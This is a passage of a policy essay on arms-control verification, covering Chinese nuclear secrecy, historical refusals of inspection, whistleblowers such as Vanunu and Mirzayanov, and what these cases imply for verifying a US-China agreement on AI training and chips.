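If weakness were the main cause of China's secrecy, its position should have begun to soften over the past decade, as its arsenal grew relative to America's. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) puts the Chinese stockpile at around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) also estimates about 600, with more in production, and the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile shrank from about 4,600 to about 3,700 over the same decade, so the American advantage fell from roughly 18 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1.

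China's official statements on nuclear transparency have barely changed. In 1993 a member of its legislature told an international conference that the countries with the largest arsenals had to disclose theirs first. In 2010 China told other NPT members that transparency should be voluntary and should not reduce any country's security. In 2020 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that American "hostile policies" obliged China to keep some ambiguity, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. In its November 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office repeated that transparency must be voluntary and held that openness about intentions and policies mattered most. The white paper gave no warhead total, and the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that it offered only a limited explanation of the build-up.

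China has become a little more open in practice. In September 2024 it notified other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks China may become more willing to take voluntary steps of this kind as it grows more confident in its arsenal. Wu argues that China should take such steps, but he expects Chinese strategists to resist until they believe their forces can survive a first strike.

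China is still far behind, so supporters of the weakness explanation can reasonably say that its prediction has not yet had a fair test. They can also point to secrecy rules that, according to Wu, survive through inertia, such as one that kept the missile force's headquarters off every map even after foreign leaders had visited it.

But secrecy was also useful because it left China free to expand its arsenal. In 2016 Wu dismissed speculation that China had thousands of warheads. He was right, but the arsenal has since passed both limits he suggested announcing. According to Semafor, Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist, attributes the build-up largely to a belief in Beijing that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. A government that believed this would want to parade its new missiles, as China does, but would have little reason to publish a warhead total a sixth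 of its rival's.

### Secrets kept from Chinese citizens

Some of China's secrecy has no obvious connection with foreign attack. Russians could tour the Chinese destroyer *Guangzhou* in 2007, three years before the Chinese public could. Since 2008 a regulation has required government bodies to report annually on the information they release, but the ministries of defence and state security had never published such a report when Wu wrote. Zhao notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy.

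Wu himself gives China's closed political culture as one reason for its military secrecy. He notes that countries with more military transparency have strict disclosure laws and citizens who can pressure the government. This is the best evidence that regime type contributes to China's secrecy, because barring Chinese visitors from a ship that Russians have already toured hides nothing from an enemy. But it concerns what the government discloses by default, and a state that tells its own people little can still admit 25 teams of chemical inspectors a year.

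### Britain's empty cupboard

At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, France wanted inspectors to check limits on armies and air forces because it feared secret German rearmament. Britain, a democracy with a weakness to hide, resisted. For more than a decade its governments had planned military spending on the assumption that no major war would break out for ten years, and its military supplies had run down.

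In cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman quote, the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal stocks that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". It considered this level acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried as much about France, a friendly country, as about enemies. Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and French inspectors who saw the empty stores might stop believing the promise.

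Britain still had an empire and one of the two largest navies in the world, but it wanted to hide the difference between its real strength and its reputation, as Khrushchev did in 1955. Parliament and the press had not exposed that difference, since the cabinet still had a secret to protect. Britain did accept limits on battleships, which needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch.

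### American limits on inspection

The United States was the strongest military power in the world when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Its negotiators had pressed for on-site inspections, while China's wanted tighter limits on them. By Wu's account, the two countries switched positions once the treaty was complete, with the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcoming inspections and the US Senate attaching conditions to them. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection that another member has requested. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States.

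The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the American negotiator announced that the United States would not accept the draft even with changes, saying it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant in Nevada and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government described both as defensive research, but they would have been hard to explain to visiting inspectors.

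The United States had good reason to doubt that cheats could be caught, since a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria and clean up within days. That doubt does not fully explain its decision, because European governments whose drug companies also had secrets to protect were ready to accept the protocol. China now supports a binding protocol with verification. It risks little by doing so while American opposition makes such a protocol unlikely, just as the United States risked little by calling for inspection when Moscow was certain to refuse. In September 2025 Trump proposed to enforce the biological convention with an AI verification system, without saying what access other countries would have to American laboratories.

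### Separating the explanations

If accepting inspectors depends on regime type, democracies should accept them whether they are strong or weak, but if states refuse inspectors because they are weak, strong states should accept them whoever governs.

| Case | Expected from regime type | Expected from weakness | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the early 1930s, a democracy weaker than it seemed | Acceptance | Refusal | Refusal |
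| United States, 1997 to 2001, a strong democracy | Acceptance | Acceptance | Limits on chemical inspection and rejection of the biological protocol |
| China since 2015, an autocracy growing stronger | Continued secrecy | Growing openness | Continued nuclear secrecy, with chemical inspections |

Regime type correctly predicts China's nuclear secrecy but not the policies of the two democracies, Britain and the United States. Weakness explains Britain's policy but not that of the United States, and its prediction for China has not yet been borne out.

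Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains these cases better, because it depends on what inspectors would see at a particular site. Inspectors would have found empty stores in Britain, commercial and military research in American laboratories, and little of strategic value in a Chinese chemical factory. But almost any refusal can be made to fit the trade-off afterwards, since every site holds some secret. A fairer test compares sites within one country at the same time, so that neither the regime nor the country's overall strength varies. The trade-off predicts China's different treatment of chemical factories and missile bases, but not the closed destroyer, which regime type helps explain.

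### Second place in AI

Chinese leaders might object to an AI agreement because it would reveal their disadvantage and make it permanent. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to get a deal that binds both countries. Goldstein and Salib had already argued, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), that collaboration was the rational American response after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models.

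The history of nuclear testing gives this argument partial support. China rejected the 1963 test ban, which it saw as an attempt to stop it from getting the bomb. But in 1996 it signed a complete ban, which it has never ratified. By Wu's count, it had carried out 45 tests by then and the United States 1,050, so the treaty would keep China in second place. China could accept this because a country with a few warheads that can survive an attack can deter one with thousands. It is unknown whether a somewhat weaker AI system would protect a country from a stronger one in the same way. If it would not, countries would find it much harder to accept second place in AI.

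The United States has much more computing power than China, but the gap is poorly measured. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China about 15 percent, but the dataset covered only a small part of the world total. The gap depends partly on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington as having to choose between bargaining with China over chips and strictly enforcing its controls on them.

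Suppose China has a million advanced chips and the United States five million. At the speeds assumed earlier, China could complete about 13 training runs of 10^27 operations in a year and the United States about 63. A cap on the size of each run would stop the United States first and let China catch up to the same limit. American companies could still run five times as many experiments and serve more customers. A freeze on each country's total number of chips would preserve the whole gap, so Salib's objection applies much more strongly to a freeze than to a cap on individual runs.

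The American record suggests the opposite prediction, that the leader will resist inspection because it has more secrets worth stealing. In AI, those would include training methods and the models themselves. Both predictions could be right if they apply to different kinds of inspection. China would object most to a chip count, which would show how far behind it was and perhaps how many chips it had smuggled in. The United States would object most to inspectors who could interview its engineers or examine its models. Each government could then propose a kind of inspection that it could accept but its rival could not.

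Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. China's general position is that transparency should be voluntary. The chip-tracking bill before Congress exempts every chip inside the United States. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress argued that an agreement on the pace of AI would require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Self-interest may be enough to sign one, but carrying it out would require both governments to reveal things they now keep secret.

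Wu thought a rough total was harmless for warheads, but a rough chip count would not be enough for a cap on training, because even a small error could hide a forbidden run.

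## Whistleblowers and citizens as a source of evidence

A data centre missing from every chip inventory would still need builders, electricians, engineers and accountants, and any of them could reveal it. Societal verification relies on citizens, employees, journalists or exiles, rather than inspectors, to detect violations. It could catch some of what an imperfect chip count misses. But it works only where people dare to speak, so it probably depends on a country's form of government more than any other kind of monitoring does.

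### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s two Americans, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, separately proposed that people should report their own governments' treaty violations to an international authority. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) describes the details others added. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted the United Nations to offer informants rewards and asylum. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false. Khrushchev, who was refusing more than three test-ban inspections a year, reportedly said in September 1960 that he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time" (Portnoy 1971, *Arms Control Procedure*), but no treaty ever tested this.

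In a 1958 poll in six democracies, at least half the respondents in each country said they would report secret weapons-making. Scientists and engineers were more willing to report it than other respondents, at 84 percent compared with 69 percent. But the question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and Portnoy doubted that every respondent had pictured their own government.

He thought the scheme needed people willing to report, a safe channel, a public that knew enough to recognise a violation, and a way to sort true reports from false ones. Ordinary post might serve as the channel, because each side could mail test letters from inside the other's territory and see whether they arrived. He cited the European Commission on Human Rights as an example of sorting, since it had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent without asking the accused government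 for a reply. In arms control, the rival's intelligence service could screen the reports first by comparing each one with what it already knew.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime American bomb project, revived the idea of citizen reporting after the Cold War for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He argued that a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection was acceptable for other weapons but not for nuclear ones, because a few hidden bombs would let one country blackmail the rest. He therefore proposed national laws making it citizens' right and duty to report violations. Rotblat conceded that inspectors would have to be more vigilant in countries that were not democracies, though he thought a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. His reasoning applies to AI to the extent that a single hidden training run would be decisive.

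### Three disclosures

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years in the underground plant at Dimona that American visitors had failed to find. He smuggled in a camera and took more than 60 photographs. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) used them to describe a factory making 40 kg of plutonium a year, and scientists who studied his evidence estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, ten times as many as earlier estimates. Outsiders could check parts of the story, such as whether the reactor could produce that much plutonium. At its original size it would have made less than 10 kg a year, but the newspaper thought it had probably been enlarged to 150 megawatts, which would be enough to make 40 kg in about 270 days.

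The CIA had concluded in August 1974 that Israel had produced and stockpiled a small number of nuclear weapons, according to History News Network's *CIA reveals*. West Germany's foreign intelligence service still had no proof in 1985, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. Vanunu therefore changed the public estimate of the arsenal's size more than he changed what Washington believed, and he hardly changed policy. Weiss (2018) describes decades of silence about the arsenal from both Israel and the United States.

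Israeli agents drugged and abducted Vanunu on 30 September 1986, five days before the article appeared. He served 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement. In September 2026, 22 years after his release, Israel still barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners (Hall 2026, *40 years later*). Israel's high court had earlier refused to let him leave because it accepted that he still held secrets and wanted to reveal them (The Irish Times, *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*).

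Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. He ran the department that checked whether traces of its work could be detected outside. In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the weekly Moscow News that the institute had developed a new and more powerful class of agents, now known as novichoks, while Moscow was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. How much Western intelligence services knew beforehand remains unclear. German news organisations reported in 2018 that Germany's intelligence service had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s, after Mirzayanov spoke.

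The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992, and a closed court began trying him in January 1994 for revealing state secrets. Prosecutors dropped the case two months later, and he moved to the United States. His disclosure had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. The treaty forbids making any poison for use as a weapon, but its list of chemicals that members must declare did not include novichoks. Members added them in 2019, the year after someone used one to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in England.

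On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a fuel plant. That December, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security concluded from commercial satellite images that it was probably for enriching uranium. American intelligence was already watching the site before the announcement. Several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave the group its information, though the group credits its own network inside Iran.

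Natanz had the largest effect of the three. The IAEA's director visited in February 2003 and saw more than a hundred centrifuges. Iran was not yet obliged to declare the unfinished plant, but the inspections that followed uncovered nuclear material and experiments that it should have reported years earlier. By the end of 2003 Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment and signed the Additional Protocol. The exiles in Washington were beyond Tehran's reach. However, the US government had listed their group's armed wing as a terrorist organization since 1997, and it closed the group's Washington office in August 2003. Nobody has publicly identified any informants inside Iran, so what happened to them, if they existed, is unknown.

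In the Israeli and Iranian cases, the public learned something that at least one intelligence service already knew. Publicity did not matter over Dimona, but it did over Natanz, because the IAEA could ask Iran about a public accusation without exposing anyone's spies, and because the United States wanted an answer. Israel, which had the longest record of competitive elections of the three countries, also imposed the harshest known punishment. Mirzayanov spoke out when Russia was opening up, and foreign scientists and reporters followed his case. A few years earlier, he would probably have stayed in prison.

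### Protecting people who report on AI

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to the first version of Google's Gemini. These people need a way to talk safely even if their own government is watching their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a verifier-guarded building near the company's offices. The company would have to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to say, and every visit would last the same length of time so that nobody could pick out the informant.

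An employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about his or her own work and tell the verifier if they were false. The two sides would agree on the questions in advance, so employees could report back if the verifier started asking about trade secrets instead. Baker and colleagues also mention asylum, and cash rewards that the verifier would pay only after confirming an allegation by other means. These measures might still fail against a small, loyal team.

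Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend asylum guarantees, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places. They estimate that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year. Most of the verification hardware would take much longer, but their estimate assumes that the governments want to do this.

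*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty that would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. Retaliation would violate the treaty, non-disclosure agreements could not prevent a report, and member states would offer asylum and safe passage. The asylum provision has some precedent. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

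Two other provisions would weaken these protections. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, but the researcher's home state could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. A Chinese engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret data centre with a Chinese official in the room. The draft also requires its executive council, which would include the United States and China, to agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site. Even if an engineer escaped and reported a hidden cluster, the accused government could block the inspection, though refusing would look suspicious.

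### What the law protects now

California gave AI workers new protection on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a tenth of the illustrative cap. If employees responsible for managing serious safety risks report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, the developer may not punish them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Older California law protects other employees who report lawbreaking to the government. Three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the law's future is uncertain.

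The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports to Congress or federal agencies about AI security flaws and violations of federal law. People on classified government projects have separate channels, mainly inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

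The European Union opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports about AI companies in November 2025. Under the AI Act's timetable, the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. But the Act excludes AI used solely for the military or national security, and the protections do not override national rules on classified information. They would be most useful for exposing a hidden site if the informant worked for a European supplier.

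China encourages people to report companies to the authorities, and sometimes pays them for it, but reporting the state to foreigners can be a serious crime. Officials can classify scientific and technological information as a state secret, and supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. The revised state-secrets law that took effect in May 2024 restricts foreign travel by people with access to secrets, including for a period after they leave their jobs. According to news reports in March 2025, some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. Such people could not travel to a neutral country for an interview without their government's permission.

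An American engineer is therefore much safer than a Chinese one when reporting to their own government. A treaty would need engineers to report to the other side's inspectors, and the difference there is smaller. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects an American who tells Beijing about a secret training run, and the Espionage Act could apply if the run was for the armed forces. An agreement would have to change the law in both countries, and in the United States a court could enforce that change against the government.

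### How much silence proves

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that China has a hidden site, and Chinese analysts think the same about the United States. If nobody reports a site, how much each side should lower its estimate depends on how many people would know about one and how likely each would be to speak. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that each person decides independently whether to speak.

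| People who would know | Chance that each would report | Chance of at least one report | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 percent | 59 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 300 | 0.03 percent | 8.6 percent | 9.2 percent |
| 30 | 0.3 percent | 8.6 percent | 9.2 percent |
| 30 | 0.03 percent | 0.9 percent | 9.9 percent |

If the first row describes the United States and the second China, silence from whistleblowers and citizens more than halves suspicion of the United States but barely changes suspicion of China. This is the case that regime type still matters. Portnoy expected the same imbalance in 1971, when he proposed that a ban on multiple-warhead missiles rely mainly on the openness of American society to show American compliance, and on the detection of missile tests to show Soviet compliance.

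Whistleblowing leaves the more open country more exposed. An American president who cheated would run a 59 percent risk that someone would talk, and a Chinese leader less than 9 percent. American negotiators could reasonably ask for stricter inspection in China to make up the difference. Beijing could reply that it had agreed to equal obligations, and that leaks from American companies also reveal how far ahead those companies are. But exposure helps an honest government by making its promise easier to believe.

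The third row shows how a democracy could lose that advantage. A secret American project with 30 carefully chosen people would be as unlikely to leak as a Chinese one with 300. India's bomb team of about 75 kept its secret until the 1974 test. Beijing would have to guess which row applied. It could also point out that Washington prosecutes leakers too. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later an appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised the programme, but Snowden, who had by then found refuge in Russia, still faced criminal charges.

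People in autocracies also sometimes speak out. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired Chinese military surgeon, told foreign journalists that the authorities were hiding cases of SARS, a deadly new disease, in Beijing. Within weeks the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. Some writers whom Portnoy cites expected more informants in the Soviet Union than in the West, because more people there resented the government. But people whose resentment motivates them to inform still need a safe channel and a way to protect their families.

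Reports can also be false, which makes an accusation from a closed society, like silence from one, harder to interpret. The Iranian exiles wanted to overthrow their government, and their armed wing had fought on Saddam Hussein's side against Iran. They were right about Natanz, but in 2015 they announced another secret enrichment site near Tehran and illustrated it with a photograph of a vault door that came from a company's website. If a false report reaches the verifier in 5 percent of cases, whether or not a hidden site exists, a report from a country in the table's first row would raise a 10 percent suspicion of a hidden site to 58 percent. A report from a country in the second row would raise it only to 23 percent.

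Rotblat wanted to discourage hoaxes by ignoring anonymous reports, whereas the draft superintelligence treaty accepts them. Where informants risk prison or death, ignoring anonymous reports would lose most of the true ones. It makes more sense to judge a report by whether outsiders can check its details, as they could with Vanunu's photographs. If an engineer reported the address of a data centre, for example, outsiders could check it without knowing the engineer's name.

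### What hardware could replace

At declared sites, trustworthy recorders and random re-runs could largely make up for a lack of whistleblowers. People would still help catch attempts to tamper with the equipment, which Baker and colleagues note would require its own accomplices.

Chip records, satellite images and spies would have to be much better at finding undeclared sites in a country where people are afraid to talk. If these methods had a 50 percent chance of finding such a site, adding potential informants like those in the table's first row would raise the chance to 80 percent. Potential informants like those in the second row would raise it only to 54 percent, and the other methods would have to improve from 50 to 78 percent for the combined chance to reach 80 percent.

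Some witnesses to a hidden Chinese site might live outside China. Baker and colleagues include suppliers of chips, energy and other equipment among the people who would know something about such a site, and an employee of a Taiwanese chip factory or a Dutch machine maker has much less to fear from Beijing than a Chinese engineer does. China's dependence on foreign suppliers therefore partly makes up for the silence of its own engineers. As China learns to make more of its own chips, this source of evidence will shrink.

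Automation could reduce the number of potential whistleblowers everywhere, because a project that leaves most of its research to AI needs fewer people. Baker and colleagues consider requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government planning to cheat could leave that training out, but it would need people to do so, and any of them could report it.

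## What the cases and the statistics show together

An engineer in a democracy is more likely to report a hidden data centre, but that does not settle whether democracies admit inspectors more readily or cheat less often. The table compares eleven arms control episodes. Its entries on power and threats to rulers are rough judgments.

| Case | Regime | Relative power | Threat to the ruler | Recent political change | Access accepted | Deception found |
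|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1932 | Democracy | Weaker than it seemed | Elections only | New coalition, 1931 | None | Hid its empty stores, but broke no limit |
| Israel, 1961–69 | Democracy | Weaker than its patron | Elections only | New prime ministers, 1963 and 1969 | Short guided visits | Secret plutonium plant |
| India, 1974 | Democracy | Weaker than the nuclear powers | Elections and strikes | None | No inspectors at the reactor | Nuclear test despite a "peaceful" promise |
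| United States, 1997–2001 | Democracy | Strongest | Elections only | New president, 2001 | Limited chemical inspection, no biological inspection | Secret germ research, officially defensive |
| South Africa, 1989–93 | Elections for a white minority | Strong locally, isolated abroad | Expected loss of power | New president and reform | Full from 1991 | Hid its former bombs until 1993 |
| Soviet Union, 1955–63 | One-party | Much weaker | Failed party revolt, 1957 | New leaders after Stalin | An offer of two or three visits, later withdrawn | Bluffed about its arsenal |
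| Soviet Union, 1986–87 | One-party | Rough parity | Low | New leader, 1985 | On-site inspection | Banned radar and germ weapons |
| China since 2015 | One-party, more personal | Weaker, but gaining | Apparently low | More power for Xi | Chemical factories, some nuclear plants | None established |
| Kazakhstan, 1992–95 | Increasingly autocratic | Far weaker | Low | Independence, 1991 | Full | None known |
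| Libya, 2003–04 | Personal | Far weaker | Mainly from abroad | None | Full for nuclear sites | Hid mustard-gas shells |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Personal | Far weaker | Extreme | Defeat and revolt, 1991 | Full on paper, often obstructed | Hid real programmes until 1995 |

### Which explanation fits which case

Regime type is a poor guide to which states accepted inspectors. South Africa's white minority government and two autocracies, Kazakhstan and Libya, opened their whole nuclear programmes, while none of the four democracies accepted anything comparable in these episodes. The Soviet Union resisted inspection under Khrushchev and later accepted it under the same party. Weakness could explain the resistance of Britain and Khrushchev's Soviet Union, but Libya and Kazakhstan were weaker still and opened up. Fear of overthrow explains much of Iraq's obstruction. The Soviet, South African and Kazakh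 decisions to accept inspectors followed a recent change of leader or government, though Libya's did not. South Africa, Kazakhstan and Libya also had something to gain from opening up, and by the time inspectors arrived they had few nuclear secrets that an enemy could use.

Evasion does not follow regime type closely either, since Israel, India, Iraq, Libya and the Soviet Union all misled other governments. Regime type had more influence on what happened after a lie. Saddam's officials feared him and were used to telling him what he wanted to hear, so they could not correct a false declaration cleanly.

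The table gives little information about how governments interpret evidence, because it describes the state under inspection rather than the state judging the evidence. The United States overlooked signs of a bomb both in democratic Israel and in Pakistan under military rule, which suggests that their usefulness to Washington mattered more than shared democracy. But Tomz and Weeks's survey respondents were less willing to attack a democracy's nuclear sites than an autocracy's. This is the only one of the three effects for which an experiment has separated the influence of regime type from that of friendship and strength.

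Eleven cases cannot do the same. If each of four explanations (regime type, weakness, threat to the ruler and political change) can be present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, so at least five have no case. The cases also influenced one another, since Gaddafi had watched what happened to Saddam.

### Arms control agreements since 1713

Vaynman has collected a much larger set of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. That is roughly one every 17 months, only slightly more often than wars between states. This broad set includes demilitarised zones, the ban on biological weapons, and the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany.

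Vaynman's dissertation tests whether political volatility makes agreements more likely, using data on whether pairs of states signed an agreement and how much information it required them to share. Vaynman distinguishes upheaval at the top, such as a new leader or cabinet, from upheaval below, such as demonstrations, riots and strikes. Using logit models, a standard method for estimating how a condition changes the odds of an event, Vaynman found that both kinds of upheaval made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other influences on arms control. Monitoring followed the pattern of hedging and risking, in that it was light between states that had already cooperated and intrusive between hostile ones.

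The dissertation reports these effects as odds ratios, which are easy to misread when an event is rare. Suppose a pair of rivals signs an agreement in 1 percent of calm years, and volatility doubles the odds. The chance rises to about 2 percent, so about 98 of every 100 volatile years still pass without an agreement. Volatility can therefore be important in explaining why a treaty was signed when it was, even if it is of little use in predicting the next one.

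Vaynman examines pairs of democracies in the book's cross-tabulations, alternative explanations and robustness checks. In summarizing the results, Vaynman credits volatility and prior relations and does not cite democracy. This is some evidence against a large effect of regime type on whether states sign, but it is limited because democracies change leaders on a schedule, so regime type and volatility overlap. If democracy affects arms control partly by producing new leaders, a model that holds turnover constant removes that part of its effect.

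Vaynman's case studies also fit more than one explanation. In 1977 Egypt had food riots and Israel elected its first Likud government, and two years later the two countries signed a peace treaty that provided for observers in Sinai. Iran accepted intrusive nuclear inspection in 2015, after Hassan Rouhani won the presidency. India and Pakistan, which had both recently changed governments, settled in 1999 for lighter measures such as notice of missile tests. Vaynman explains the difference by each pair's earlier relations, which had eased a little between India and Pakistan during the 1990s. But India and Pakistan both had elected governments, while Egypt and Iran were autocracies dealing largely with democracies, so a theory based on regime type would also have predicted lighter monitoring in South Asia. For the United States and China, which are hostile and differently governed, both theories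 predict that any agreement would need heavy monitoring.

The statistics agree with the Soviet and South African cases, in which new leaders changed course. They fit Libya badly, but one exception does not refute a claim about likelihoods. The statistics also cover only how agreements begin, not how long they last. A change of president in Tehran helped produce the 2015 agreement, but a new American president withdrew from it three years later.

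### Cooperation between democracies and autocracies

Other researchers have tested the effect of regime type directly, but mostly on ordinary diplomacy. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, uses a game-theoretic model of how domestic institutions affect a leader's ability to make credible promises, survive a failed policy, and change course. The model implies that two democracies, or two autocracies, will cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. A democratic leader makes more credible promises but suffers more at home if the other side breaks its word, which makes an autocratic partner a bad risk. Two autocrats make less credible promises, but each can withstand the other breaking its word.

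Leeds tested this on COPDAB, a dataset of countries' actions toward each other from 1948 to 1978, drawn from news reports and graded on a scale from voluntary unification to full-scale war. The results matched the model. On this evidence, the trouble between Washington and Beijing comes from the difference between their systems, not from China's system alone.

*Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), by Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez, compares types of autocracy using computer-coded news reports from 1990 to 2004. They expected autocracies to cooperate more if their leaders answered to someone, could not change policy at will and governed fairly openly. One-party states are the autocracies most like democracies in these respects, and they did cooperate more than military or personal regimes. The result is mildly encouraging about China, at least under collective party leadership.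 It fits the contrast between Gorbachev's Politburo and Saddam's court, but not the case of Gaddafi.

Trade complicates both results. *What Drives International Cooperation?*, which examines World Trade Organization negotiations, found that democracies cooperated more with each other and with various autocracies only when they traded heavily.

Leeds's finding is compatible with the history of inspection, because it rests on a count of friendly acts, which measures something close to trust. Rivals use inspection when they lack that trust, and some of the most intrusive inspections on record took place between a democracy and a one-party state. Two friendly governments may cooperate every day without sending inspectors to each other's missile factories, because neither sees the need.

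### Votes at the United Nations

Votes in the UN General Assembly are closer to the subject, although voting for a resolution is a much smaller concession than opening a laboratory to inspectors. *Democracy and State Support for Arms Control* (2025), the first worldwide statistical study of the question, found that more democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons. It found no such relationship overall for nuclear weapons. Democracies tended to back nuclear resolutions only when other democracies had co-sponsored them, so who had drafted a proposal seems to have mattered to them as much as what it limited.

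The same kind of data bears on the rival explanations. Several scholars have named threats from other states as the main reason governments oppose arms control, but Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, points out that the evidence has come from only a few cases. Rivalry with a major power does seem to matter for weaker states. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, it reduces their support because major powers shape negotiations so that the limits fall mainly on their rivals. Rivalry between two major powers made little difference. This supports the argument from weakness, but for a different reason. Khrushchev and the British Admiralty feared what inspectors would see, whereas these states seem to fear unequal terms. China has raised both objections, but how far the finding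 applies to it depends partly on whether it is still the weaker party in AI.

A ruler who faces threats at home may still support arms control. Risse (2025), in *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, found that governments fighting civil wars gave more support to conventional arms control overall, and argues that they design such measures mainly to keep weapons from rebels. Saddam feared inspectors because they might help his enemies at home, but a ruler who expects an agreement to weaken his domestic enemies has a reason to support it. The same could apply to AI if a government wanted to keep powerful models from its domestic opponents.

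### Counting the cheats

Research on evasion is thinner, and part of it measures the pursuit of weapons rather than broken promises. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personal dictatorships were significantly more likely than any other regime type to pursue nuclear weapons. According to PoliSciData's summary, they argue that such rulers face fewer constraints and are especially drawn to the bomb as protection against threats to their regimes. Iraq and Libya both fit this pattern. But a state can pursue a bomb without lying to anybody, and India's pursuit of one did not by itself break the NPT because India never joined the treaty.

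Kaplow (2014) uses data on violations of nuclear non-proliferation commitments and finds that states' compliance depended on the institution's track record. Where members restrain themselves in return for others' restraint, earlier cheating gives them less reason to keep their own promises. Regime type does not capture this influence on evasion. The influence would probably be stronger in an AI agreement with two main parties, since a violation by either would mean that half of them had cheated.

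Broken promises are also hard to compare, because governments choose which promises to make. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking their word, so they design alliances they can probably honour. Suppose every government keeps 98 percent of its easy promises and 70 percent of its hard ones. If four-fifths of democracies' promises are easy and only half of autocracies' are, democracies will keep 92 percent overall and autocracies 84 percent. Democracies would look more honest although the two behave identically when they make the same promise, and an AI training cap would be a hard promise for either.

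Undiscovered deception can bias the comparison in the other direction. If 20 of 100 democracies and 20 of 100 autocracies cheat, but outsiders catch 15 of the democracies and only five of the autocracies, democracies will appear three times as dishonest. Openness can also add to a country's recorded offences. In 2004, after accepting the Additional Protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. Governments may also keep quiet about cheating they have discovered, as the United States did with Israel.

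### Who accepts the Additional Protocol

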